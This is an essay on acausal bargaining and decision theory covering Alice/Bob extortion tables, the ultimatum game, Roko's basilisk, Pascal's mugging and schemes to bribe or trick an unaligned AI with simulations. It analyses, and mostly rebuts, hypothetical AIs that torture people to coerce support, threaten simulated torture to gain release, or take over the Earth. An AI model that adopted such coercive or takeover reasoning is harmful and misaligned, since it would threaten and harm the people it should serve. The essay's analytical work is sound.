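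*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) has since provided computer-checked proofs for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium: neither would gain by changing alone. In the paper's experiments, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

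None of this requires an unusual decision theory if the players can show each other their code before they act. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a player who submits a cooperative program causes the other program to cooperate. Acausal theories are needed only when one player's choice cannot affect the other's, for example because the other has already acted.

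### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice is alive now and Bob is a program that somebody will switch on after her death. Alice has Bob's complete code, understands it, and is certain he will run. She can leave him $1,000, and he will be able to find out whether she did.

Bob could influence Alice with a promise or a threat. Alice has planted a forest that is worth $10,000 to her. Bob's code might contain a promise to spend $500 planting a second forest just like it if she leaves him $1,000, or a threat to spend $500 burning down the first if she does not. These sums come from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which describes someone who threatens to spend $500 on destroying another person's $10,000 unless that person hands over $1,000.

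| Bob's code and Alice's choice | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, and she pays | +$9,000 | +$500 |
| Promise, and she does not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and she pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Threat, and she does not pay | −$10,000 | −$500 |

Alice is $9,000 better off if she pays than if she doesn't, whether Bob makes the promise or the threat. But the promise leaves her better off than if Bob had ignored her, while the threat leaves her worse off whatever she does.

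Bob has to be willing to do what his code describes after Alice has paid or refused. If he follows causal decision theory, he will keep her $1,000 without planting anything, and he will not spend $500 burning a forest to punish her once she is dead. Alice can see this in his code, so she leaves him nothing.

A Bob who follows a logical decision theory instead reasons that when Alice works out what he will do, she goes through the same calculation that he will go through later. If it ends in "plant the forest", she will have paid, and he will be $500 better off. If it ends in "burn the forest unless she paid", she will also have paid, and he will be $1,000 better off. The argument for the threat has the same steps as the argument for the promise. The threat earns Bob more because he has to spend money on a promise when it works, but on a threat only when it fails.

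Both versions depend on how well Alice can read the code. If she paid any program that looked roughly honest, Bob could look honest, take the money and plant nothing. If she paid out of a vague fear of punishment, Bob would get the money whether or not he was going to burn the forest, so he would have no reason to burn it.

### Why a policy of refusing removes the reason to threaten

Suppose Alice accepts good promises and refuses all threats, and Bob's code takes this policy into account. Threatening her would cost him $500 and gain him nothing, so he does not do it. If she followed causal decision theory instead, she would be an easy victim, because she would take his code as given and pay to save $9,000. Bob would be harmless if he followed causal decision theory himself.

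She does not have to refuse every time. If she pays with probability p, Bob's average gain from threatening her is $1,000 × p − $500 × (1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one third.

Yudkowsky suggested a policy of this sort for the ultimatum game, a standard bargaining experiment. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A causal decision theorist accepts even $1, because $1 is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this will demand $9. Refusing any offer below a fair $5 would prevent that, but then two players who disagreed by a cent about what was fair would both get nothing.

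Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair demands some of the time. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5. The responder still gets $4 most of the time, so the players lose little if they honestly disagree about what is fair. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an exact formula and compares it with how people behave in experiments.

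| Amount demanded | Chance of acceptance under Yudkowsky's formula | People who accepted | Proposer's average gain from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish very unfair demands much more harshly than the formula prescribes, but either approach makes such demands unprofitable. The exception is people who do well on a test of careful reasoning, who accepted the $6 demand 92% of the time. Demanding $6 from them earned $5.52 on average, compared with $4.95 for demanding $5.

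A policy of refusing works only against someone whose decision to threaten depends on it. You should get out of the way of a rolling boulder, because it will not respond to your policy. Bob therefore has a reason to make himself as unresponsive as a boulder, by committing to burn the forest unless Alice pays, whatever her policy is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* objects that Alice and Bob face the same problem, since each wants to be the player who ignores what the other will do. If both succeed, Alice refuses, Bob burns the forest, and each gets the worst result in the table. Yudkowsky calls this contest "precommitment warfare" and accepts that neither side has an obvious way to commit first.

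### What nobody has proved

There is no theorem that agents with logical decision theories cannot be blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such agents resist extortion in the dilemmas they examine, but this doesn't rule out a cleverer threat. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had derived his bargaining solution from a formal theory. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* quotes him saying more recently that this kind of analysis relies on results that "seem like they ought to be proven someday".

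A theorem of that kind would need a precise definition of a threat, and there is no universally accepted one. One suggestion is that a threat is something the threatener would rather not carry out. This correctly excludes a bank that repossesses a house when the owner stops paying the mortgage, because the bank does so to recover its money. But a player who turns down $4 in the ultimatum game also gives up money to influence the proposer, so this definition also counts a refusal meant to deter unfair demands as a threat.

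Another suggested test is whether the victim ends up worse off than if the other party had done nothing. That separates Bob's promise from his threat, but it is not always clear what counts as doing nothing. Suppose a man has cleared the snow from his neighbour's path for years and now wants $20 a week to continue. His proposal is an offer if the neighbour has no claim to a clear path, but closer to a threat if she had come to count on it.

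The theories also depend on questions that there is no agreed way to answer. To decide what to do, the agent has to consider what would happen if its calculation had a different result, which is like asking what the world would be like if 6,288 and 1,048 did not add up to 7,336. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which presents functional decision theory as a successor to timeless decision theory and a generalisation of updateless decision theory, acknowledges that functional decision theory faces new conceptual problems.

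Some recent work aims to make conflicts less harmful instead of proving that they will not happen. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) studies agreements that leave every player better off however the game is then played. In one example, Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. They might agree beforehand to replace a crash with a fine, but they would also have to improve the other outcomes to match, because a milder penalty alone would tempt more drivers to keep going straight. Alice and Bob cannot use this method because they would have to make a binding agreement before either of them acted.

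### The causal theorists' reply

Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. A predictor could also give a million dollars to anyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would call that a good way to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the reward in Newcomb's problem depends only on what people are predicted to choose, however they decide, so anyone can win the million by predictably taking one box.

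Both sides agree, however, that a causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her, because binding herself would cause the million to be there. For the same reason, an AI that followed causal decision theory might rewrite itself to cooperate with anyone who examined its code afterwards. But it would have no reason to change how it treated people who had already made their choices. Bob first runs after Alice's death, so if he followed causal decision theory, he would never adopt the threat. His programmers could write it into his code while she was alive, but then it would be an ordinary threat from them.

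Academic philosophers have mostly sided against Yudkowsky. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, notes that many people in the community around LessWrong take the theory very seriously but academic decision theorists do not. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the theory's advice to let the secret come out in a blackmail case, because someone who has already received the blackmailer's letter can no longer prevent the blackmail by having been the sort of person who refuses. This is a strong objection to the theory as advice for that person, but it has less force for a programmer deciding how a machine should respond to letters nobody has written yet.

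Neal defends causal decision theory by asking how a predictor could work. A realistic one would sort people into groups, such as philosophy students with high blood pressure, and look up what most people in each group had done. This could easily be accurate enough that people who take one box do better on average. But taking one box doesn't move anyone into a different group, and Neal thinks that once people see this, they will agree that it makes sense to take both.

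He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. A player who might be the simulation and chooses only the one box has an even chance of putting $1,000,000 in it and an even chance of losing $1,000. The average gain is $499,500, so causal decision theory also recommends taking one box.

Neal does not apply his reasoning to threats, and he is unsure what an AI should do in such a case, but it could give even a causal Bob a reason to burn the forest. Suppose Alice predicts Bob by running his program, and a Bob who finds he has not been paid cannot tell whether he is the real one or her test. Burning the forest will persuade Alice to leave $1,000 for the real Bob if he is the test, but will cost him $500 if he is the real one. With even odds, burning it gains $250 on average, provided that the Bob in the test cares about the real Bob's money. Alice would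 need both Bob's complete program and a computer powerful enough to run it.

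## Roko's basilisk, the argument that a future AI would punish those who did not help

On 23 July 2010, the LessWrong user Roko applied the idea of acausal blackmail to the forum's members. He argued that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known that humanity was in danger but had given too little money to protect it. In the forest example, Bob could threaten Alice only because she had his complete code, whereas Roko's readers had no such code because nobody had designed the machine he described.

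Roko called the post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He had described the burden the day before. Some people believed that the Singularity Institute was doing the most important work in the world, and wanting to give it all they could had strained their relationships. The threat took up only part of the post, but it is the part people remember. The threat reminded one commenter of "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford about an image that kills anyone who sees it. Langford called the image a basilisk, after the legendary reptile with a deadly glance, and in early 2011 another member named the argument "Roko's basilisk".

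Others had similar ideas before Roko. A LessWrong post of February 2010 described an AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of the person it is talking to unless that person releases it. According to the *Roko's basilisk* entry on RationalWiki, an online encyclopedia often hostile to LessWrong, a post the following month introduced the term "acausal blackmail" for something Yudkowsky had described at a workshop. A researcher who had shared rooms with Roko in Oxford later said that Roko's post was based on garbled versions of his own work.

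### The argument step by step

Roko was criticizing Yudkowsky's plan for what a Friendly AI should aim at. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed that programmers tell the AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be, rather than try to write down the correct moral rules themselves. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV. For example, if a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, a helper who knows the diamond is in box B gives him box B, because he wants the diamond. Yudkowsky soon described the proposal as obsolete, but people at the institute were still discussing it in 2010.

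Roko's reasoning can be set out as six steps:

1. A benevolent superintelligence may one day exist and control the world.
2. Every day without it costs lives, and humanity might die out before it arrives, so it would want people in its past to have done more to prevent this.
3. It would aim at CEV and follow a logical decision theory, so it could count the effect of people's predictions about it.
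4. It would be able to punish those people, or simulations of them if they had died.
5. Some people would foresee the punishment and give more money to avoid it.
6. Therefore, it may have bound itself to punish those who foresaw this and still gave too little.

The second step explains why a kind machine might do something so cruel. About 150,000 people die every day. If a machine could prevent those deaths, and threatening a few hundred donors got it built an hour sooner, the threat would save more than 6,000 people. A strict utilitarian, who holds that the right act is whatever produces the greatest total well-being, might accept that exchange. Roko agreed that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

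In the last step, a machine that follows a logical decision theory acts on the policy it would have wanted people to predict, as if it had promised to. It never has to make the promise, so it doesn't matter that it cannot bind itself before it exists. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* points out that "precommitment" is therefore a misleading word.

Roko also proposed a way to escape the punishment, the "trick" in his post's title. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and resolves to donate the winnings would therefore become a very generous donor in at least one branch. A commenter asked Roko whether he was doing this, and he answered "sure".

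The lottery trick does not work even if the rest of the argument does. If the lottery pays out half of what it takes in, a dollar spent on tickets produces an average donation of 50 cents across all the branches, half as much as giving the dollar directly. In nearly every branch the ticket loses and the buyer donates nothing, so an AI there would have as much reason to punish the buyer as before.

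### What Roko wanted readers to conclude

Roko wanted people to avoid building the machine, not to obey it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) recounts that a commenter told Roko threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute rather than donations. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He suggested replacing CEV with a goal that could never lead an AI to punish people trying to reduce the risk of extinction.

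Many retellings reverse Roko's conclusion. They start from the same claim, that if people build such an AI, it will punish those who did not help. Someone who accepts this claim can conclude either that everyone should help or that nobody should build the AI. Bensinger complains that websites describe the basilisk as an argument for giving money to AI research without naming anyone who has used it that way. He worked for MIRI, the institute that would have received the money, so he had an interest in correcting them, but Roko's own words support him.

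Popular versions also make the machine evil, whereas Roko's AI was benevolent and he expected most people to enjoy "a world of fun and plenty" under it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* offers a choice between becoming obsolete by helping the AI and risking eternal punishment by refusing. Roko's AI would ask people to spend all their disposable income on reducing existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The Singularity Institute regarded its own work on AI as the best way to reduce them, but on Roko's wording, money spent on preventing a deadly pandemic should presumably count too.

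A comment under Bensinger's post reduces the argument to the claim that CEV is dangerous because it is utilitarian and utilitarians will commit atrocities for the greater good. If that were all Roko meant, he could have left out the decision theory and used any familiar example of a utilitarian harming one person to save five. His version was more disturbing because the victims would be the machine's own supporters. That isn't an objection to utilitarianism as a moral theory, though, since a person can think an act is right and still not want to be its victim.

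Roko's decision to publish also seems odd, because if the argument was sound, anyone who read it became a possible target. He might have thought that warning people was worth endangering them, but this would have been the kind of utilitarian trade-off he was warning them about.

### Whom the threat could reach

Because the AI does not exist yet, its threat can influence only people who predict it. Someone who died in 1800 could not have given money out of fear of a superintelligence, so punishing that person would achieve nothing, and the same is true of people alive today who have never thought about the subject. Roko therefore expected the AI to spare those who ignored existential risk and punish some of those who worried about it. He added that anyone who gave more money because of this reasoning would become an even better target.

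Hearing the argument is not enough to make someone a target. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* notes that the threat could work only on people who also believe it, which requires accepting about five unusual ideas. A reader who thinks the argument is silly will contribute the same amount whatever the AI plans to do.

An AI that could predict each person perfectly and threatened only those who would give in would never have to punish anyone, because everyone it threatened would contribute. It would need to carry out the threat only if it made mistakes, or if it applied one rule to a whole group and some members contributed too little. Roko seems to have had a group in mind, since he guessed that the AI might punish the least generous half of the people already working to reduce existential risk. Even on his own reasoning, then, the people in most danger were those whom the threat persuaded to give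 something but not enough.

### Why carrying out the threat would gain nothing

Once the AI exists, people have already given or kept their money, and punishing them cannot change that. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle when he discussed the argument on Reddit in 2014. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore have no reason to punish anyone. The same is true of an AI that follows evidential decision theory once it knows who gave what, because punishing people would then give it no new evidence about what they had done.

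Neal's reasoning about predictors could give even a causal AI a motive to punish if the AI suspected that it was a simulation in the mind of someone deciding whether to give. But no human can simulate a superintelligence. If the AI did think it was in a simulation, a more powerful AI would more likely be running it, and RationalWiki suggests that the more powerful AI might be testing whether the simulated AI would torture people when it had the chance.

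This objection, the one most people think of first, holds only under some decision theories. It does not defeat Roko's argument, because he assumed a logical decision theory, and Yudkowsky accepted the point.

Yudkowsky's next objection applies under all of them. An AI that wanted people to fear punishment would do best if they feared it but the AI never carried it out. Punishing people would use up resources and hurt them, and bluffing would avoid both. Suppose 1,000 readers of Roko's post had each given an extra $10,000 because it frightened them. They would have given that $10 million whether or not a real machine would ever punish anyone, because they were reacting to a forum post and could not check what the machine would do.

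Even an AI with a logical decision theory has a reason to punish only if people are more likely to give to an AI that really would punish them than to one that is bluffing. How much more likely they must be depends on the stakes. Suppose each person's gift brings the AI forward by one second, which saves about 1.7 lives, half the people threatened refuse to give and are punished, and the AI considers each punishment as bad as one death. Real punishment is then better than bluffing only if it makes each person at least 29 percentage points more likely to give. If each gift brings the AI forward by a minute, about half a percentage point is enough. But if people cannot tell the two kinds of AI apart, they are no more likely to give to the one that would punish them, so it has no reason to punish, however high the stakes.

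A person would need to know a great deal about how the AI reasons to tell them apart. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. RationalWiki compares a person trying to model a superintelligence to an ant trying to model a human being. The AI's greater intelligence is only part of the problem. Today's developers have every number that makes up their language models, yet the models still surprise them. In 2010 Roko's readers did not know who would build the AI, how it would work or whether it would exist.

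A defender of the argument could say that people don't need to know the details of the AI to predict its decision. Two mathematicians who have never met will reach the same answer to a problem, and perhaps a person could likewise work out in the abstract whether an ideal agent would punish. The person's prediction and the AI's decision would then be linked. This is the best reply available, and nobody has proved it wrong. But the link would depend on an unfinished theory of ideal decisions, and the same abstract reasoning would have to account for how an ideal victim would respond.

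A policy of refusing blackmail would usually leave the blackmailer with nothing to gain, as in Alice's case. Yudkowsky recommended this policy in his first reply to Roko, though he admitted he could not yet prove it correct. It matters only against an AI that uses logical decision theory, since one that uses causal decision theory would have no reason to punish people anyway.

Frightened people may doubt that they could stick to a refusal, but like Alice, they do not need perfect resolve. RationalWiki also points out that no one has to obey a decision theory that gives terrible results. Yudkowsky suggested another defence, in which a Friendly AI could cancel out whatever a blackmailer had gained from its victims, leaving the blackmailer with no motive.

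The science-fiction writer Charles Stross questioned how responsible people in 2010 would be for the AI that punished them. If the first AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, those people had only a remote influence on the last one. Stross compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him. This is a persuasive argument that the punishment would be unjust, but Roko had already conceded that. The objection matters more as a point about incentives, because the less influence a person has, the less the AI gains by threatening that person.

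### What an AI with human values would do

Yudkowsky put the chance that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero. If he had expected this from a particular design, he wrote, he would have built a different AI. He and Roko agreed on that point but disagreed about whether coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was such a design.

Roko claimed that programmers who tried to build a Friendly AI using CEV, and followed the plan correctly, would get an AI that tortures people. Such an AI is by definition not Friendly, but that does not tell us whether using CEV would produce one.

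Roko's AI would torture people only if humans who knew more and had thought longer would want it to. Most people today would not. They accept some punishment as a way to influence behaviour, such as fines for unpaid taxes, but they want the rules announced in advance. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, forbids punishing people for an act or omission that was not an offence when it took place. Roko's AI would punish people for breaking a rule that someone had only guessed at on an internet forum.

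CEV is based on what people would want if they were better informed, so Roko could reply that such people would become utilitarians. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation to check. However, Yudkowsky's proposal required less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. Even if many people came to accept torturing donors, a substantial minority who still found it abhorrent, presumably including the donors themselves, should be able to prevent it.

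A humane AI might consider a milder penalty, such as giving less generous donors a slightly smaller share of its wealth. This is easier to reconcile with human values, but few people would give up their entire disposable income to avoid it. To persuade them, the AI would need a punishment severe enough to outweigh a lifetime of sacrifice, and the more severe the punishment, the less likely an AI with human values is to inflict it.

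This reasoning concerns what the AI wants, so it does not depend on the AI's decision theory, but it does depend on the AI being benevolent. An indifferent AI would have no scruples about torture, but it also would not care about the 150,000 deaths a day that Roko gives as its reason for wanting to exist sooner. It could still want to exist sooner to pursue its own goal.

### Copies of the dead

If the AI arrives within a few decades, most of the people who read Roko's post in 2010 will still be alive, and it could punish them directly. It would have to build copies of those who had died in order to punish them. RationalWiki doubts that this is possible, because most of the information needed to reconstruct a particular brain would be gone by then. Old e-mails and photographs might let an AI imitate someone's manner, but they do not record most of what the person remembered or felt.

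Suppose the AI could make a perfect copy of you. Yudkowsky believes that a person is a pattern of information, so the copy would be you, and you should care about what happens to it as you care about your own future. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* disagrees so strongly that it does not regard even a person's future self as the same person. Philosophers have argued about personal identity for centuries, and no decision theory will settle the question. If a person thinks the copy would be somebody else, the threat loses most of its force, and an AI that knew this would have less reason to carry it out.

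The threat might still have some force, because a copy that is not you can suffer too, and most people would make some sacrifice to prevent the torture of a stranger. But if the AI is only exploiting compassion, it has no reason to copy its victims. It could threaten to torture any innocent person, and the special danger of having read Roko's post would not depend on whose copy was suffering.

Perfect copies would also weaken Roko's explanation of why the AI is in a hurry. If it could recreate the dead accurately enough to punish them, it could also recreate the people who died while waiting for it and give them good lives. Delay would then do far less harm than the loss of 150,000 lives a day. The risk of extinction would still be a reason to hurry, because humanity might die out before building the AI.

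### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

RationalWiki lists a dozen conditions that the argument needs, among them that people can model a superintelligence, that the AI would have no better use for its resources, and that a copy counts as the original. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the probability that all twelve hold would be about one in 4,000. If two of them had only a 1% chance, it would be about one in ten million. Some of the conditions overlap, so the true probability would be higher. Roko thought the danger was much more likely. In his post he invited sceptical readers to suppose a 1% chance, and a few months later he spoke of figures more like one in 500.

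Someone who thinks the basilisk has only a tiny chance of existing may still feel that its terrible punishment is worth avoiding. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal reasoned similarly about God in the seventeenth century. He argued that a religious life requires a limited sacrifice while heaven is infinitely good, so a rational person should choose religion if there is any chance, however small, that God exists. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler examines how much the basilisk owes to religious arguments of this kind.

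Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk differ in ways that mostly make Pascal's the stronger argument. Pascal's God judges everyone, including people who have never heard of the wager, whereas the basilisk endangers only those who take it seriously. Pascal also asked for belief and a Christian life, while Roko's AI demands all of a person's spare money. But Roko did not need an infinite punishment, because he thought the probability was large enough for an ordinary expected-value calculation.

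In 2007 Yudkowsky had described a version without infinities, which he called "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people in another universe if you refuse. You don't believe him, but he can name a number so large that multiplying it by the tiny chance he is telling the truth still gives a huge expected number of deaths. If you choose by expected value alone, it seems that you must pay him, and then the next person who tells you the same story.

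RationalWiki presents Pascal's mugging as a warning against letting tiny probabilities of huge outcomes govern one's choices. Yudkowsky meant it as an unsolved problem. He was sure he would not pay the mugger, but he could not find a flaw in the calculation. Robin Hanson suggested that the more people are supposedly at your mercy, the less likely you are to be the one among them who decides their fate. If the probability falls as fast as the number of victims rises, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

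Hanson's answer does not help against the basilisk, because the person who decides is also the victim. It does help to assume a limit on how bad any outcome can be for one person. Below some probability, even the worst punishment is then not worth a lifetime of sacrifice. People already accept a small risk of a horrible death when they drive to a concert. But this answer would not reassure someone who believed the odds of punishment were one in 500, a far greater risk than driving to a concert.

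### A rival AI that punishes the helpers

The usual objection to Pascal's wager, which applies whatever the odds, is that Pascal considered only one god. There might also be a god who rewards honest doubt and sends people to hell for believing out of self-interest, as those who accept the wager do. Yudkowsky made the same point in the original discussion of Roko's post, noting that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite policy.

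Suppose that giving away all your spare income costs you 10 units of well-being, and that the punishment costs a million. Call the AI that punishes people who did not give the basilisk, and the AI that punishes people who did give its rival. If p is the chance of the basilisk and q is the chance of the rival, the expected losses are

giving: 10 + 1,000,000 × q

refusing: 1,000,000 × p

| Chance of the basilisk | Chance of the rival | Expected loss from giving | Expected loss from refusing | Better choice |
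|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | none | 10 | 2,000 | Give |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,010 | 2,000 | Give |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 2,010 | 2,000 | Refuse |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 400 | 2,510 | 2,000 | Refuse |

Roko's argument corresponds to the first row, where giving is the obvious choice. If the rival is as likely as the basilisk, the two threats cancel out and only the cost of giving remains. In general, giving is better only if p exceeds q by more than one in 100,000.

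A worse punishment does not fix the argument, because it makes the decision depend more on the difference between p and q. If the punishment is a billion units instead of a million, giving is better as soon as p exceeds q by one in 100 million. But refusing becomes far worse or far better depending on whether p or q is larger, and nobody can estimate the chances of imaginary machines to eight decimal places.

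An AI has an obvious interest in rewarding or frightening people into building it, and none in punishing those who helped it. The basilisk is still not necessarily more likely than its rival, because different AIs would want different kinds of help. An indifferent machine, for example, might have existed ten years earlier if donors had not paid for safety research. By Roko's reasoning, it should punish people who gave money to reduce existential risk, since the fear of this would have made them give less. It would also lack the human values that make Roko's own AI unlikely to torture anyone. Anyone who thinks that an indifferent superintelligence is more likely than a benevolent one, as Yudkowsky now does, should if anything expect more danger from giving than from not giving.

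Ellison's AM is another rival to the basilisk. It hates people for creating it, so such a machine would naturally punish those who helped.

In a comment under Bensinger's post, the rival AIs compete for support. One demands a person's whole income, and another makes the same threat but asks for a single cent. If people can support only one, they will choose the cheaper, so the first AI will lose. This suggests that a machine that needed human help would be foolish to demand as much as Roko's does, though choosing the cheaper AI would not protect people from the other if somebody built it anyway.

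According to RationalWiki, Roko himself compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager in 2020 and said that the same objection refuted it. The objection doesn't depend on any particular view about decision theory or personal identity. It would fail only if someone had specific evidence that one possible machine was more likely than the others. For example, the leaders of an AI company might announce that their machine would one day punish everyone who had refused to invest, but that would be an ordinary threat from living people, which could be reported to the police.

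## Thought experiments in which reward takes the place of punishment

In the forest example, Bob could influence Alice with a promise as well as a threat. Some writers have imagined similar promises between people and far more powerful beings. In the most detailed versions, people make the offer and a hostile AI has to decide whether to believe it.

### Simulators as judges

Most of these ideas rely on the possibility that someone who seems to live in the ordinary world is inside a computer simulation. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations like ours reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

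Suppose one civilisation in a thousand reaches maturity, and each of those runs a million simulations of its own history. There are then a million simulated histories for every thousand real ones, so about 99.9% of people like us are in simulations. Bostrom argued that anyone with no evidence either way should assign the same probability to being in one. The argument assumes that a computer program can be conscious. It also assumes that the simulations would use little of a mature civilisation's computing power. Bostrom estimated that a planet-sized computer could simulate the mental lives of everyone who has ever lived using less than a millionth of its power for one second.

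Bostrom added that if nobody can be sure of living in the real world, everyone has to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. The simulators might be in a simulation too, which would give them the same reason to behave well. He called this "a truly virtuous circle". But nobody can tell from the argument what the simulators want. They might be historians who never interfere, or might reward people for being entertaining. Bostrom thought the implications for daily life were "not all that radical", and that the best way to learn how simulators had set up the world was to study it in the ordinary way.

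In *The Hour I First Believed*, published on April Fools' Day 2018, Scott Alexander offered a half-joking reason why the judge would be good. He imagined superintelligences in different universes predicting one another, making bargains and merging into a single being that pursued all their values. He identified this being with the moral law. It could reward good people by simulating many copies of each of them at the moment of death, so that they would probably find themselves in the simulation. Unlike Roko's AI, it would ask people only to be good. However, the merged being would reflect the values of its members, and if most of them were indifferent to people, it might be too.

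### Rescue simulations

Roko's post also described a hoped-for reward. In the few branches of reality where the gamble in his "quantum billionaire trick" succeeded, the winner would use the money to help create a good superintelligence. Roko suggested that this superintelligence could then trade acausally with the unfriendly AIs that had taken over other branches, in return for "rescue simulations" in which people from those branches would go on living.

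Like the threat, this hope means little to anyone who thinks a copy of them would be somebody else. It also requires the winners in the few successful branches to carry out the rescues for all the others. If the gamble succeeds in one branch in a hundred million, each winner has to carry out a hundred million rescues. That might be feasible for someone with the resources of a galaxy, as long as each rescue uses little.

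### Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

In a 2007 message to SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, Rolf Nelson proposed that people make an offer to a hostile AI. He imagined a rogue AI whose only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the Earth into a giant computer to do it. In this scenario, nothing people do beforehand can make that outcome less likely, but they can publicly promise what they will do if they build a Friendly AI instead.

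The promise is that the Friendly AI will create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. The people let the copy run until it believes it is about to destroy humanity. If it goes ahead, they switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it changes its mind and makes itself Friendly, they let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read about the promise on the internet could not tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it might spare people to be safe.

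Nelson also suggested leaving the details to the Friendly AI. People would ask it which promise would have worked best, then act as though they had made that one. On his blog he wrote that the plan should use at most about one part in 100,000 of humanity's resources after the singularity. In return, he wanted an improvement at least as large in proportion, such as cutting the risk of destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%.

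A commenter on LessWrong objected that the rogue AI could rewrite itself to ignore such threats before it looked at the outside world. The people running the copy would then see that switching it off achieved nothing. This tactic works against the punishment in Nelson's plan but not the reward, because an AI that made itself unable to notice a reward would only be worse off.

In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson listed other ways the plan could fail. People might lose interest in keeping their promise once they were safe, which he called a "credibility gap". Other possible simulators might matter more to the AI. The AI might also ignore the argument, since the possibility of being in a simulation never leads people to change their behaviour. He had earlier discussed a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr Evil learns that his enemies have made a perfect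 duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, in case he is the duplicate, but was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson guessed that Elga would not surrender.

### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi, a contributor to LessWrong, set out a more generous version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). It goes as follows:

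1. In some branches of reality, people build a superintelligence that shares their values, and they go on to settle a large part of the universe.
2. They run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build a superintelligence, convincing enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
3. When a hostile AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, they watch what it does.
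4. If it leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and rewrites itself so that it can never harm them, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets.
5. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten itself, they stop it. The most it can then expect is a computer to run on.

The standard example of an indifferent superintelligence is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In this thought experiment, the AI loses one planet by sparing people if its world is real, but gains ten if its world is a simulation.

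| Chance that the AI is in a simulation | Average gain from sparing people, in planets |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.89 |
| 10% | +0.1 |
| 50% | +4.5 |
| 90% | +8.9 |

Sparing people is worthwhile for the AI if the chance that it is in a simulation is above one in eleven, and the simulators can raise that chance by running more simulations. The AI can still take the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, but by then it will have made itself unable to harm people.

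Sparing humanity may require an AI to give up much more than a planet. The fastest way to expand into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would kill everyone, so sparing people could delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If expanding aliens are also competing for space, he estimates the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. He thinks people would willingly offer more than that to save their families.

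Matolcsi does not claim that the plan would prevent every death. An AI racing to take over might use nuclear weapons if they improved its chances, and losing a few planets from its reward would not stop it. The plan also raises a moral problem, because the simulated people might be conscious and suffer in the takeovers. He would prefer to replace them with actors or with imitations that feel nothing. If that were impossible, he would give them an afterlife good enough that they would be glad to have existed.

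### Who would pay

Nate Soares had argued in 2022 that no decision theory would make a superintelligence share the universe with people. In the comments under Matolcsi's post, he objected that the simulations were a distraction. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in all branches can compare what it gives up in the branches where AIs win with what people give it in the branches where people win, without knowing which branch it is in. Matolcsi agreed that for such an AI, a million simulations that each offer ten planets are worth the same as one that offers ten million. He still wanted to run the simulations in case the first AI to take over reasoned less perfectly.

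The price then depends on how often people win.

| Share of branches in which people win | Planets they must offer for each planet an AI spares |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | more than 1 |
| 1 in 10 | more than 9 |
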